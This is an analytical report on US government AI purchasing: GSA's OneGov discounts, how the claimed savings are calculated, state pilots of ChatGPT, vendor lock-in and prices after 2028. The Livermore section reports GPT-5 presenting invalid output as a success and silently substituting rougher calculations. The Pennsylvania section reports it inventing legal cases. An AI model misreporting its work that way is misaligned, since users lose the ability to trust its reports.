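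Few agencies publish figures on active use. The most detailed breakdown comes from the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Lessons from Pennsylvania’s Generative AI Pilot with ChatGPT* (2025), a report on a yearlong trial. By the end, 30% of participants used ChatGPT consistently for many tasks, 18% used it for one or two tasks, and 48% used it occasionally. The other 4% did not use it, but the state thinks the true share is higher because people who gave up on ChatGPT may have ignored the survey. All participants had volunteered, and the state offered them training and weekly office hours, so employees who are just given an account would probably use it less.

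Slides from the State of Georgia, prepared in early 2026, listed more than 200 licenses in use in a ChatGPT pilot and more than 6,500 messages, or roughly 30 per license. A frequent user could send that many in a few days. Use was heavier at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which has its own chatbot. The CDC says more than 10,000 staff have held over 3 million chats, or about 300 each.

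Account figures also exclude unofficial use. FedScoop cited a July 2026 Thomson Reuters study in which 27% of government professionals reported using AI tools their organization had not approved. An official account may replace a tool these employees already use, in which case the agency gains better data protection but not necessarily more productivity.

### How GSA calculates its savings

GSA announced in September that OneGov had saved the federal government about $1.68 billion, including about $1.4 billion from AI agreements. MeriTalk had earlier reported savings of $800 million, and GSA then published *OneGov Saves Taxpayers $1.1 Billion in First Year* in April.

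A GSA spokesperson explained the method in Washington Technology's *GSA hits one-year mark for OneGov* (2026). For each purchase in its transaction records, GSA calculates:

(standard commercial price − price paid) × quantity

Where GSA has no transaction records, it adds savings that the vendors report. GSA did not say how much of the total comes from vendors, who have an interest in reporting large savings. It is also unclear what quantity GSA uses when a whole agency pays $1. It could be the number of accounts opened or the number of people entitled to one.

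GSA calls the result "estimated cost avoidance", meaning money that agencies would have spent at the standard price. A discount saves an agency money only if the agency would otherwise have bought the product. For example, an agency that gave ChatGPT to all 2,000 of its employees under the $1 deal would have paid $382,000 at the earlier contract price of $191 per user, but it saved close to that much only if it would otherwise have bought all 2,000 licenses.

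| Without the $1 deal, the agency would have bought | Savings by GSA's method | Money the agency actually saved |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 licenses | $382,000 | $382,000 |
| 200 licenses, for the keenest staff | $382,000 | $38,200 |
| None | $382,000 | Nothing |

The agency in the bottom row still got a useful product for $1, but its budget did not shrink and taxpayers did not get $382,000 back.

The $1.4 billion works out at about $400 for each of the 3.5 million federal employees in GSA's September estimate, twice what agencies had been paying per user for ChatGPT Enterprise. Some employees have access to several products, which would raise the average, but GSA also calculates from the standard commercial price, and agencies often had lower prices already. The government probably would not have spent $1.4 billion on these tools within about a year at full price.

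Some of the savings are real, since an agency that was already paying for ChatGPT could stop. Smeltzer also said some agencies had used the OneGov deals to negotiate their own contracts outside GSA, according to FedScoop.

Under the 2026 agreement, the same formula could let an agency report larger savings every year by spending more. In the earlier price example, the 2,000-person agency pays $288,000 a year for services that would cost $936,000 at standard prices. By GSA's method it saves $648,000, although its bill has gone up from $1. If its staff use three times as much, the bill rises to $864,000 and the savings rise to more than $1.2 million. Comparing what agencies paid with what they got for it would be a better way to judge the agreement.

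### The Pennsylvania pilot

Pennsylvania gave ChatGPT Enterprise to 175 employees in 14 agencies between March 2024 and March 2025. The participants included lawyers, construction project managers and Office of Administration staff, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Nearly half had never used ChatGPT. The state surveyed participants every two weeks for about eight weeks and again at the end, and 136 gave feedback.

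In the final survey, participants estimated that they spent an average of 35 minutes a day using ChatGPT and saved 95 minutes. When OpenAI announced the $1 deal in August 2025, it wrote that Pennsylvania employees had "saved an average of about 95 minutes per day", without mentioning that this was their own estimate. The state, by contrast, warned that the participants were not a representative sample and that their experience did not predict what other employees would gain.

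Ninety-five minutes is about a fifth of a working day. If all 175 participants saved that much, the state gained the equivalent of about 37 extra employees. An increase that large should lead to shorter backlogs or more finished cases, but Pennsylvania's report has no such measure.

The pilot could have been worthwhile even if participants greatly overestimated their savings. The state paid $108,000 for licenses, training and support, or about $617 per participant, according to Spotlight PA (2025). If an hour of staff time costs $45, each participant had to save about 14 hours to cover that. That would take nine working days at 95 minutes a day, or about eight months at five minutes a day. This assumes people spend the saved time on something useful.

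The report's concrete examples are more convincing than the average. Companies with state technology contracts had to comply with 93 policies that ran to more than 500 pages, and employees used ChatGPT to help cut the number of policies to 34. An outsider can count the policies before and after, although ChatGPT was only part of the work. A human resources employee also built a custom version of ChatGPT that checks 3,600 position descriptions when someone asks how to classify a job.

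At the start, participants expected to use ChatGPT for six tasks on average, but in the surveys they reported about half as many. Some forgot to try it, and others were too busy to learn. One said that ChatGPT would probably have eased their heavy workload, but they didn't have time to work out how.

### The North Carolina pilot

North Carolina's treasurer ran a smaller trial in 2025. OpenAI describes it as a 12-week pilot in which 85% of participants had a positive experience. The NC Department of State Treasurer's *Lessons from NC Treasurer’s Office Generative AI Pilot with ChatGPT* (2025) reports that only 36 employees took part and that they returned 38 surveys between them. No whole number of people out of 36 rounds to 85%, so the figure probably describes a smaller group who answered that question.

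Participants estimated that they saved 15 to 30 minutes a day at first and 30 to 60 minutes or more by the end. There was barely one survey per person, so hardly anyone can have answered both times. The increase may therefore reflect different people answering rather than the same people getting better at using ChatGPT.

The department modeled its report on Pennsylvania's. Both reports give 85% for positive experiences, which could be a coincidence, but both also quote a participant as saying that ChatGPT "made the final product more fitting for the target audience". Someone may have copied the comment from the earlier report, so I would not treat the two pilots as fully independent evidence.

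The treasurer's staff described specific time savings. One person reviewed a vendor's audit request in 30 to 40 minutes instead of 90. Another identified 25 fast-food franchise owners in the state within seconds, a job that used to take hours of cross-checking. State Treasurer Brad Briner said the pilot had identified millions of dollars in unclaimed property, which is money the state holds until it finds the owner. OpenAI repeated this in September but called the property "potential". Staff still have to confirm each match and return the money, and neither statement includes the amount returned so far.

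### Estimated time and recorded time

Surveys like these are a good way to learn which tasks employees find the tool helpful for, what annoys them and why some stop using it. A manager deciding what training to offer would learn a lot from the Pennsylvania report.

Employees' self-reports are much weaker evidence on time saved. To estimate the saving on a memo, an employee has to imagine how long it would have taken without ChatGPT. People who enjoy a new tool may overestimate that time and forget their failed attempts with the tool. They also can't see how long a colleague spends correcting the result. Some of the memos may be ones that nobody would have written before, and producing those doesn't free any time.

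In an evidence review, researchers find and summarize studies on a question. The UK government's *AI assisted vs human only evidence review* compared a review that researchers did by hand with one they did using AI tools, and recorded the hours spent.

| Phase | Hours with AI | Hours without AI | Difference with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanning | 16 | 23 | −7 |
| Selection | 14 | 10 | +4 |
| Analysis | 15 | 34 | −19 |
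| Synthesis | 18.5 | 32.5 | −14 |
| Revisions | 27 | 18.25 | +8.75 |
| Total | 90.5 | 117.75 | −27.25 |

AI cut the total time by 23%. It halved the time for analysis and synthesis, but selection took four hours longer and revisions took nearly nine hours longer. A survey taken after the synthesis phase would have shown a large saving but not the extra time later spent on revisions.

The UK measurement is better than Pennsylvania's, but it is only one comparison. Part of the 27-hour difference may be due to the researchers rather than the tools, and a review of a different subject could have a different result. The UK researchers also found that people need time to learn to write precise instructions, so practiced users might do better.

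Agencies could collect similar data from systems they already have. OpenAI describes a hospital organization that measures time savings from timestamps in its electronic health records instead of asking staff. A benefits office could do the same with the dates it opens and closes each case, as long as it also checks for mistakes and appeals.

The free license also makes it easier to run a randomized experiment. An office could randomly choose half of its caseworkers to get ChatGPT first, then compare the two groups' output after three months. It would learn whether ChatGPT helps before paying for everyone's tokens. Massachusetts could do this as it introduces ChatGPT to its executive branch.

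### Newer examples from agencies

OpenAI's September announcement has a list of successes at public agencies, some of which have published their own accounts.

#### Literature reviews at the CDC

According to OpenAI, the CDC sped up literature reviews that used to take days or months. It produced most initial reports in under 30 minutes, and 92% of participating experts reported productivity gains.

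The CDC's own advice is more restrained. In 2025, the agency internally evaluated "deep research" tools, which search the web in many steps and write a report with citations. Its *Considerations for Agentic Research in Public Health* recommends them for tasks such as a first synthesis of the literature on an emerging health threat, but tells health departments that they do not replace a traditional literature review. The tools cannot reach many subscription journals, and the CDC wants a subject expert to check the output before anyone uses it for a decision.

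The two accounts are compatible because OpenAI's 30 minutes refers to "initial reports". The CDC advises against using deep research when there is too little time to refine the request and verify the answer, so a finished review would take longer.

The usual time saving is probably hours rather than months. Travis Hoppe, the CDC's acting chief AI officer, said staff commonly spend three to four hours researching a subject in depth, according to FedScoop's *CDC releases AI strategy, guidance with eye toward ‘agentic’ uses*. Cutting that to half an hour of drafting and an hour of checking would still be a good result.

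#### The CDC's estimate of hours saved

The CDC also estimates that its chatbot as a whole saved 41,460 staff hours and $3.7 million in labor, and that each dollar spent produced $6.27 in benefits. The agency made the tools broadly available in February 2024 and did the analysis in June 2025, according to GovCIO.

The CDC's estimate of 41,460 hours saved in 16 months averages about four hours for each of 10,000 staff. Pennsylvania's participants would have saved that much in less than three days. The CDC's user count may be more recent than its estimate of hours, so the average could be somewhat higher, but not by enough to match Pennsylvania's. Volunteers in a pilot are more likely to find good uses than a whole workforce, and they may also estimate their savings more generously.

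The CDC's figure is also an estimate, from an unpublished analysis that combined usage records, estimated labor rates and industry benchmarks for time saved. If the benchmarks came from enthusiastic users elsewhere, the figure is probably too high.

One CDC team used the chatbot to analyze 4,500 quarterly reports from grant recipients. The agency estimates that this saved 5,500 hours, or about 1.2 hours per report, which assumes staff would otherwise have read every report closely. If they would have read only a sample, the chatbot still made the analysis more thorough, but it freed fewer than 5,500 hours for other work.

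#### Georgia's tax forms

OpenAI says Georgia's Department of Revenue cut the time to digitize a tax form from "as much as two weeks" to 15 minutes. This is the weakest example on the list because its only source is one sentence from OpenAI. "Digitize" could mean turning a paper form into an online one or copying the information from completed forms, which are very different jobs. OpenAI also compares the longest time under the old process with a single time under the new one. An online tax form needs testing and approval before the public can use it, and the 15 minutes is unlikely to include either.

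The State of Georgia (2026) wrote in July that employees in its ChatGPT pilot had found practical ways to use the tool for research, summarizing, drafting and software development. The state said the greatest benefit was more time for work that needs human judgment.

#### Livermore's fusion model

The best-documented example comes from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a federal research center in California. OpenAI says ChatGPT cut work on a preliminary fusion model from months to hours. Brian Spears, the physicist who did the work, describes it in a chapter of *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025).

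In the type of fusion Livermore studies, a laser compresses a small capsule of hydrogen fuel until its hot center ignites. The burn then has to spread into the colder, denser fuel around the center. Spears wanted to know how the density should rise between the two regions for the burn to spread fastest. He asked GPT-5 Pro to build a simplified model in which the fuel does not move, then varied the steepness and curvature of the rise. The burn spread fastest when the density rose gently near the hot center and more steeply farther out. GPT-5 Pro also helped him work out a theory that roughly matched the simulations.

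Spears spent about six hours on the project. He estimated that the same work would have taken him and two good postdoctoral researchers a month or two, about six person-months in total, and called this a compression of about a factor of 1,000. At 160 working hours a month, the factor is closer to 160. That is still a huge gain, but nobody did the work the slow way for comparison.

Getting these results required an expert. GPT-5 set up the equations well, but Spears called it "a bad designer" when it had to find conditions that produced interesting results. It returned noisy or invalid output and reported it as a success. It also replaced detailed calculations with rougher ones without telling him. It was very good at fixing problems once he pointed them out.

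Spears may have missed a discrepancy between the chapter and the program printed at its end. According to the chapter, the model accounts for the distance that alpha particles, a product of the fusion reaction, travel before they heat the fuel. The printed program includes a function for that distance but never uses it, and treats the fuel as heated where the reaction happens. The theory depends partly on alpha particles heating fuel farther out, so its match with the simulations is weaker support than it appears. The printed program may differ from the one Spears ran. Either way, a physicist with decades of experience could publish the discrepancy without noticing it, and an ordinary office has fewer people who could find one.

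Spears treats the result as a starting point, so OpenAI's word "preliminary" is accurate. Nicholson (2025) reported in *OpenAI Forum Explores How AI Can Accelerate Scientific Breakthroughs* that simplified models like this one can help the laboratory choose which expensive supercomputer simulations to run.

Newer models still require an expert. In *Assessing Language Models for Scientific Applications*, Radha, Meyerhofer and colleagues (2026), from Los Alamos National Laboratory and the chipmaker NVIDIA, tested 22 models on 250 fusion questions. They asked each question three times, and the models had no internet access. The most advanced models scored highest but still made critical physics errors, especially in numerical calculations. The tests included GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, so the GPT-6 models that governments can now buy may do better.

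### Errors and the time to check them

In November 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6.2 Astra, at its highest effort setting, guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly, a figure the firm calls the "hallucination rate". The model's answers would be easier to check if they showed where its knowledge was limited.

The rate does not mean that 59% of the model's answers are wrong. It covers only the questions that the model failed to answer correctly, and measures how often the model gave a wrong answer instead of admitting that it did not know:

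hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + questions declined)

The share of a model's answers that are wrong depends on how hard the questions are as well as on its hallucination rate. If an employee asks 100 factual questions and the model can answer 70 correctly, a hallucination rate of 59% means it answers about 18 of the other 30 wrongly and declines to answer 12. About one in five of the 88 answers the employee receives is then wrong. If the questions are easier and the model can answer 95 correctly, it gets about three wrong and declines two, so only 3% of the answers the employee receives are wrong.

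The firm tests factual knowledge, while much government work is rewriting or summarizing text that the employee supplies. GPT-6.2 Astra is available only in Work and Codex, so the figure does not apply to the models in ordinary chat. Still, the figure means that staff cannot assume a confident answer is correct. They need to check the facts that ChatGPT adds from its training data, such as names, dates, regulations and court cases.

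A participant in the Pennsylvania pilot used ChatGPT for legal research. It repeatedly cited cases that seemed directly on point, but when the participant looked them up, they did not exist or did not contain the law it described. ChatGPT apologized and then made similar mistakes. "The answers were almost never correct," the participant wrote. The pilot used models from 2024 and early 2025. Current models are much more capable, but a lawyer still has to look up every case.

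Pennsylvania's participants named writing, brainstorming and summarizing most often in describing both ChatGPT's successes and its failures, so managers cannot solve the problem by allowing only "safe" tasks.

A second AI model can help with the checking, but it is not enough alone. Radha and colleagues used three models to grade the answers to their fusion questions. The researchers reviewed a sample of 30 grades and agreed with all 30. In another case, one model gave full marks to an answer in which the other two found a critical error. An agency that used only that model as its checker would have approved the answer.

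Omissions are harder to catch than false statements because the employee has nothing on the page to check. In the North Carolina pilot, comparing two documents took "20 seconds" with ChatGPT instead of 20 minutes. Another comment was that the changes ChatGPT found were correct "but not always complete". To be sure it had not missed any, an employee would have to spend the 20 minutes comparing the documents by hand, which would be sensible for a contract but may be unnecessary for an internal memo.

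## Rival offers, dependence and the price after 2028

ChatGPT is one of five AI assistants with a special price on GSA's buying page, so an agency that finds too many mistakes in its answers can try another. GSA listed these offers on November 25, 2026:

| Product | Price | Until | Eligible governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise | 50% off tokens | December 2028 | Federal, state, local, territorial, tribal |
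| Anthropic's Claude Enterprise | 40% off tokens | January 2029 | Federal, state, local, territorial, tribal |
| Google's Gemini for Government | $0.47 per agency | February 2027 | Federal |
| xAI's Grok for Government | $0.42 per agency | March 2027 | Federal |
| Perplexity's Enterprise Pro for Government | $0.25 per agency | March 2027 | Federal |

A federal agency could order Gemini, Grok and Perplexity for a total of $1.14. The 2,000-person agency in the earlier price example would pay $288,000 a year for ChatGPT. If its staff mostly draft letters and summarize documents, it has little financial reason to choose ChatGPT before spring 2027.

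But the nominally priced offers could end soon after an agency has trained its staff. GSA's table doesn't specify whether the end dates are the last day to order or the last day of access. Under the $1 ChatGPT deal, access ended on the same day for everybody, so an agency that orders Gemini in January 2027 should ask whether it is buying a year of access or a few weeks.

Many agencies may have another option in software they already use. In late August, GSA listed Microsoft's Copilot assistant as free for the first year, in an agreement that also discounted Microsoft's office programs.

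### Why 50% off can cost more than 40% off

The government gets 50% off OpenAI's list price and 40% off Anthropic's, so Claude is cheaper for a task whenever its list price for that task is less than five-sixths of ChatGPT's. If a coding task costs $10 at list price with ChatGPT and $8 with Claude, the agency pays $5.00 for ChatGPT and $4.80 for Claude.

An agency could find O and A by giving both products the same 20 real tasks and comparing the total cost, including staff time spent on corrections. Comparing prices per million tokens isn't enough, because each company splits text into tokens differently, so the same report can come to a different number of tokens in each system. One model may also need more attempts or write a longer answer.

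The discounts may also cover different services. Anthropic applies its 40% discount to Claude Enterprise, Claude for Government and its API, and plans to extend it to purchases through cloud providers (*Expanding our partnership with GSA*, 2026). OpenAI's published terms don't make clear whether its discount covers API use, so an agency that builds its own software has a firmer promise from Anthropic. But OpenAI explicitly waives its license fee, while Anthropic doesn't mention one in its announcement, so a buyer would need to ask Anthropic whether any fixed charge remains.

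Security requirements may determine the choice before price does. Claude for Government has FedRAMP High authorization, while OpenAI's own hosted products are authorized only at Moderate. But Claude Enterprise, the product in GSA's table, was still seeking Moderate authorization in late October.

Anthropic also competes with Daybreak. It says more than half of US states have taken part in its cyber defense program, but not how many flaws those states fixed. Its evidence of time savings, like OpenAI's, relies on users' own estimates. In a four-week pilot in Utah, 71% of 34 developers reported saving at least 20 hours.

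### From nominal fees to metered prices

OpenAI moved first, announcing usage-based pricing in September 2026, when the Claude and Gemini deals were about to expire (Robles, *GSA unveils new, token-based OneGov discount with OpenAI*, 2026).

A week later, Anthropic extended its $1-per-user offer to October 31, as Will reported in *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month* (2026). On October 27, Anthropic adopted token pricing, as OpenAI had. Wilkinson wrote that consumption-based pricing had already rapidly replaced per-user charges in private companies.

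Google extended its 47-cent price until November 15, and then until February 2027. Will's *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini* (2026) reported the second extension in FedScoop three days after the November deadline. Short extensions keep the price low but make planning hard, because agencies can't tell whether another will follow.

It's not certain that Google will also switch to charging by token. In August, Carahsoft told customers on its Gemini page that they would have to renew at a per-user price, according to FedScoop. But such notices are a weak guide, since Carahsoft's ChatGPT page described tiered pricing based on the number of users, and a month later OpenAI announced an offer with no per-user charge. In 2029, both the price and the way it is calculated could change.

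### How a cheap trial can become expensive

Jessica Tillipman, the procurement specialist who criticized GSA's draft AI clause, published a paper on the nominal OneGov prices in March 2026. She argues that these prices can cause the government to lose its bargaining power in four steps.

First, a nominal price makes the purchase look "exciting and low risk", in the paper's words as quoted by FedScoop. Officials have little reason to study the cost over several years when the first year costs a dollar. Many could not have done so anyway, because most suppliers did not publish their renewal terms.

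Next, employees save projects, write instructions that suit one model and build ChatGPT into their routines. The office may also stop using the older method or lose the people who knew it.

Switching to another product then means retraining staff, rebuilding what they made and accepting slower work for a while, even if the price is the same. Tillipman calls this "unwinding months of institutional dependency".

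Finally, Tillipman writes that "the leverage agencies have today will not survive renewal." The supplier knows when an agency would find leaving painful, which makes the agency's threat to leave less believable, so the agency gets a worse price.

#### Putting a price on dependence

Suppose 600 of the example agency's 2,000 employees rely on ChatGPT for many tasks, which is the share Pennsylvania found in its pilot. If each needs ten hours to learn another product and rebuild saved work, at $45 an hour, switching costs $270,000 in staff time. Then:

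highest yearly premium = cost of switching ÷ years the agency expects to use the new product

Spread over three years, that is $90,000 a year. OpenAI could charge up to that much more than an equally good rival before switching would save the agency money. If staff needed only two hours each, the maximum premium would fall to $18,000 a year. The agency can therefore strengthen its bargaining position by keeping its instructions and documents in a form that other products can use.

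Tillipman distinguishes this behavioral lock-in from technical lock-in, where an agency's software or data works with only one supplier. According to FedScoop, she thinks the OneGov deals may not create technical lock-in, but that behavioral lock-in has already begun. She told a webinar in August that she would "weep" if she had to destroy her Claude account and the projects in it.

The distinction is less clear for agencies that have built their own tools on OpenAI's services. To switch, Pennsylvania would have to rebuild and test its custom version of ChatGPT for checking 3,600 position descriptions, although it could move the descriptions easily. An agency that has written software around OpenAI's API would have even more to replace. But nearly half of Pennsylvania's participants used ChatGPT only occasionally, and most of them could probably switch in an afternoon.

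ProPublica treats an earlier Microsoft offer as a cautionary tale for the AI discounts. When the Biden administration asked technology companies to help improve the country's defenses, Microsoft pledged $150 million in technical services and offered government customers a "free" security upgrade. The comparison can help show what might happen when a free period ends, but it is imperfect because a security product can be built into an agency's whole computer system, while many employees use ChatGPT in a separate window.

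#### The first renewal

Tillipman made her prediction before the September agreement, so the agreement is an early test of it. The example agency's bill rose from $1 to $288,000 a year, as she might have expected, but at its current use the agency still pays less than it would have at the contract price that applied before the $1 deal.

So GSA evidently still had some bargaining power. Nominally priced offers from OpenAI's rivals may have helped, since OpenAI was trying to sell a metered product to agencies that could get Gemini for 47 cents. This renewal was also an easy test of that power, because agencies had used ChatGPT for little more than a year. When the current agreement ends, they will have had it for more than three years, and some will have built much more around it.

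Tillipman's main proposal is to settle the later price before agencies adopt the product. She also wants limits on pilots, records of how dependent agencies are becoming, and published renewal terms for every OneGov deal. The 2026 agreement improves on the $1 deal in one respect, because agencies can now see what their usage costs. But neither GSA nor OpenAI has published a price for 2029.

### What OpenAI stands to gain

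OpenAI can make money from the agreement while it lasts. If each of the one million government employees who already have access used $24 worth of ChatGPT a month at list price, OpenAI would receive $144 million a year at half price. That usage would be profitable if serving it cost less than half the list price, but OpenAI has not published those costs, so outsiders can't tell whether it is.

On standard terms, the same employees would bring in $468 million a year, more than three times as much. OpenAI would not get all of that by ending the discount, because some agencies would close accounts and others would leave. Still, the potential increase is a reason OpenAI might accept a low price now to gain regular customers in 2029.

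The discount also costs OpenAI less than it seems. If an agency would not have bought ChatGPT at full price, OpenAI loses nothing by selling to it at half price, as long as the payment covers the cost of serving it.

Anthropic's figures give a rough idea of how large the market could be. In its announcement, the company estimated the savings from its discount at $1 billion. If that estimate counts only the 40% discount, governments would have to use $2.5 billion worth of Claude at list price, and pay Anthropic $1.5 billion, to save that much. That may be optimistic, but Anthropic reported that usage across federal civilian agencies had grown about 20-fold in a year.

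Kshirsagar and Chen (2026) argue more generally, in *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap*, that AI suppliers now compete mainly to embed their products in customers' operations, and only secondarily to have the best models. Investors' money lets suppliers charge low prices to win customers who are still choosing, and switching costs later protect the suppliers from competition.

This fits the OneGov deals well, but Kshirsagar and Chen wrote about business customers and did not study GSA, so it is an inference that OpenAI is following the same strategy with governments. OpenAI says it wants public employees and cyber defenders to have the best tools. It may also expect lower prices to bring in more usage, and it could have all of these motives at once.

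The federal agreement can also bring OpenAI other customers. OpenAI has already based its California offer on it, and a city is more likely to trust a product in GSA's catalog.

### The rule on buying-in

Federal purchasing rules define "buying-in" as making an offer below anticipated costs in the expectation of recovering the loss later (FAR, *3.501-1 Definition*, 2026). The company might expect to raise the contract amount after the award, for example through overpriced changes, or to receive later contracts at "artificially high prices".

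The $1 deal was almost certainly below cost for any agency with many active users. It is much harder to show what OpenAI expected. A company that gives away a trial and later charges its usual price hopes to recover the money, but that price may not be artificially high. On standard terms, the example agency would pay the same as any business with the same usage. The September price is lower still, so it is an even weaker example of an artificially high price.

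The half-price tokens could be a new case of buying-in if OpenAI is selling them below cost and expects to charge an inflated price after 2028. The first condition depends on the cost of running the models, which is unpublished.

Even a clear case of buying-in would not automatically cancel a contract. FAR's *3.501-2 General* (2026) requires the contracting officer to make sure that the company does not recover its loss through contract changes or through follow-on contracts "subject to cost analysis". In a cost analysis, the government examines the supplier's costs. Agencies usually buy commercial software by comparing market prices instead, so this protection would rarely apply to a ChatGPT renewal.

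The rule's advice on preventing the problem is more useful. Under it, the government should seek a price commitment for as much of the program as practical, through a multiyear contract or priced options, which let the buyer extend at a price agreed in advance. GSA followed part of this advice by securing a 27-month discount, but OpenAI can still change the list price. An option to keep the 50% discount through 2030 would have gone further, though neither party has announced one.

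These provisions come from the FAR text effective March 13, 2026. According to the law firm Schwabe, the officials rewriting the regulation said they kept, "with minimal deletions", the part that includes buying-in.

#### Ask Sage's protests

Ask Sage, a competitor that sells AI tools to government, tried to stop the $1 deals in August 2025 by challenging GSA's agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It argued that the agreements broke pricing rules, avoided required competition and could create lock-in, according to Washington Technology's *Ask Sage protests a third OneGov AI agreement* (2025). It also objected that the products lacked FedRAMP authorization, which OpenAI obtained in April 2026.

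The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which hears companies' complaints about federal contracts, did not decide whether any of this was true. It dismissed the ChatGPT protest on December 18 in *Ask Sage, Inc* (2025) because GSA had added the offer by modifying Carahsoft's existing contract, and GAO does not review how agencies administer their contracts. GAO also found that Ask Sage was not an "interested party" because it had not bid directly for the contract, according to Washington Technology's *GAO dismisses protests challenging GSA's $1 Gen AI pacts* (2025).

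The dismissal therefore leaves open whether a $1 price is lawful or wise, but it suggests that a competitor would have trouble challenging the 2026 agreement if GSA added it to a reseller's contract in the same way. A future price increase may also face little outside review, which makes the terms agreed beforehand more important.

### GSA's denial and the case for competition

GSA rejects the idea that OneGov creates lock-in. It tells buyers that agencies can still choose the products that suit them, and that competition continues among software makers, among the companies that install their products, and on each order. GSA said this before the 2026 agreement, but the reasoning still applies.

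This is a good reply to the claim that agencies have to buy ChatGPT. It doesn't fully answer Tillipman, whose concern is that they could find stopping too inconvenient. An agency may be legally free to choose Claude and still face the $270,000 retraining cost in the example above.

Competition limits what OpenAI can charge. If its price rose far above Anthropic's or Google's, heavy users would have good reason to switch, since they would save the most. An agency that places a new order each year can also invite rival offers each time, as long as it does not ask for ChatGPT by name. It should judge the products on sample work, since employees who have used ChatGPT for two years may otherwise prefer it just because they know it.

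OpenAI's discount ends in December 2028 and Anthropic's in January 2029, so an agency that wants to avoid one company's price increase may not yet know the other's new price. The two companies could compete harder because thousands of governments will be choosing at once, or both could decide that large discounts are no longer necessary.

GSA also argues that negotiating as one buyer gives the government more power, and OpenAI would pay more attention to the whole government than to one small agency. But agencies place their own orders, which weakens this advantage because GSA cannot promise OpenAI that agencies will buy a certain amount, or move all agencies to Claude if OpenAI refuses a fair price.

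The strongest part of the reply is that the agreement requires no spending commitment, so a dissatisfied agency can stop ordering. But a government that commits to nothing has less to offer in exchange for a guaranteed price in 2029. Some large agencies may prefer to promise a minimum amount of usage in return for that guarantee, once they have enough records to forecast it safely.

#### USAi

A federal agency can also stay free to switch models by using USAi, GSA's platform for models from several companies. The platform's assistant lets employees use different models in one place, and its console shows officials how their agency uses AI. GSA also provides evaluations to help users choose a model for a particular task.

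This reduces behavioral lock-in because employees can change models without learning a new program. If OpenAI raised its price, an agency could send routine summaries to a cheaper model and keep OpenAI's for work that needs it. The agency could also compare models itself throughout the year, instead of starting only when a contract is about to expire.

USAi used to be free, but by November 25, GSA listed its price as a "platform fee plus passthrough usage costs", so agencies pay for both the platform and their use of the models. GSA does not give the fee amount in that listing or explain whether the OneGov discounts apply to usage through USAi. Without the discounts, an agency could pay twice as much for OpenAI's tokens through USAi as it does in ChatGPT, plus the platform fee.

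An agency can think of the USAi fee as insurance against dependence on one vendor. In the switching example, dependence could cost up to $90,000 a year, so a much smaller fee might be worthwhile if USAi made switching easy. A fee above $90,000 would be hard to justify for this reason alone. USAi also creates some dependence, since staff would get used to GSA's assistant and GSA can change the fee. States, counties and tribes cannot buy USAi under the listed terms.

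### When access ends for other reasons

A government can lose a supplier for reasons other than price. By March 6, 2026, the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, although the Pentagon's systems were reportedly still using Claude to help identify targets in Iran, according to George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026). OpenAI negotiated its own agreement with the Pentagon at the same time.

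The dispute was over how the military could use the models. Anthropic had sought restrictions in its contract, while OpenAI's agreement allows "any lawful use", as Tillipman explains in a separate paper. She adds that OpenAI runs the models in its own cloud and controls their safety systems, so it might limit their use in practice more than Anthropic's contract would have.

Anthropic's legal dispute with the Pentagon was continuing in late October, when GSA announced the new Claude discount. Civilian agencies could therefore get a better offer from a company that the Pentagon had labeled a risk. That is awkward for an agency deciding whether to depend on Claude, but ChatGPT could run into similar trouble. California is asking a judge to order changes at OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, and a future administration could quarrel with OpenAI as this one did with Anthropic.

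A price guarantee would not help in such a case. An agency that relies on ChatGPT for urgent work needs another approved product that at least some employees know how to use. Anthropic also requires no minimum spending, so keeping Claude ready should cost little if Anthropic charges no license fee. The security review and occasional practice would take staff time, but it is better to do this work before an interruption.

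### The bill in 2029

The 50% discount could continue, change or end after December 31, 2028. The table shows what the example agency would pay if OpenAI kept its current license fee and list prices.

| Terms from January 2029 | Annual bill at current use | Annual bill if use triples |
|---|---|---|
| Same as now | $288,000 | $864,000 |
| Free license, full-price usage | $576,000 | $1,728,000 |
| $15 license fee, half-price usage | $648,000 | $1,224,000 |
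| Standard terms | $936,000 | $2,088,000 |

The main risk for heavy users is losing the token discount. The license fee is a bigger risk for an agency whose staff rarely use ChatGPT, but the agency could avoid much of that increase by closing unneeded accounts.

GSA has reportedly obtained three protections that could help. Bot Mutiny attributes them to a summary on GSA's OneGov page, but they are missing from the September news release and the November buying page. Bot Mutiny did not read the spreadsheet with the agreement's details, so agencies should ask GSA for the wording before relying on them.

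#### Most-favored pricing

A most-favored pricing term usually means the seller cannot give a comparable customer a better price. If OpenAI offered a large bank 60% off for similar use, GSA might be able to demand the same discount. This would help GSA during the agreement, but only if it can find out what the bank pays.

The best-price term would do little about a list-price increase, because the government could pay more and still have the best price available. The term may also expire with the agreement. To protect agencies in 2029, it would have to apply to renewals and preferably come with a limit on list-price increases.

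#### Usage and savings reports

OpenAI reportedly has to give GSA data on how much agencies use ChatGPT and how much they save. The usage figures could help GSA estimate the 2029 bill, find agencies with growing costs and tell a rival supplier how much business it might win.

The reports would reduce OpenAI's advantage over GSA but not reverse it, since OpenAI already has the usage data and can see which agencies rely on it most. The savings figures would be less useful, because under GSA's method they grow whenever agencies spend more at the same discount. GSA should also ask for OpenAI's cost of serving government customers, though a private company would have good reason to refuse.

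#### The one-year checkpoint

GSA and OpenAI reportedly plan to assess progress after a year, around October 2027 if they count from the start of the agreement. The summary mentions no right for GSA to reopen the price or require OpenAI to renew the discount. Even without those rights, GSA could use the review to negotiate terms for 2029 while it still has more than a year to prepare an alternative.

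Even that may be slightly late for budgets. Federal agencies normally send their requests to OMB about a year before a fiscal year begins, so they will be planning fiscal 2029 in the summer of 2027. The agreement will cover only the first three months of fiscal 2029. If standard terms followed, the example agency would pay $72,000 for October through December 2028 and $702,000 for the remaining nine months, a total of $774,000. An agency that budgeted $288,000 again would run out of money in the spring.

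Most states have a different problem, because their fiscal years begin in July and the agreement will end halfway through one. A state could ask OpenAI to hold its current terms until June 30, 2029. It would be more likely to get that extension if it asked in its first order, before hundreds of employees have made ChatGPT part of their work.
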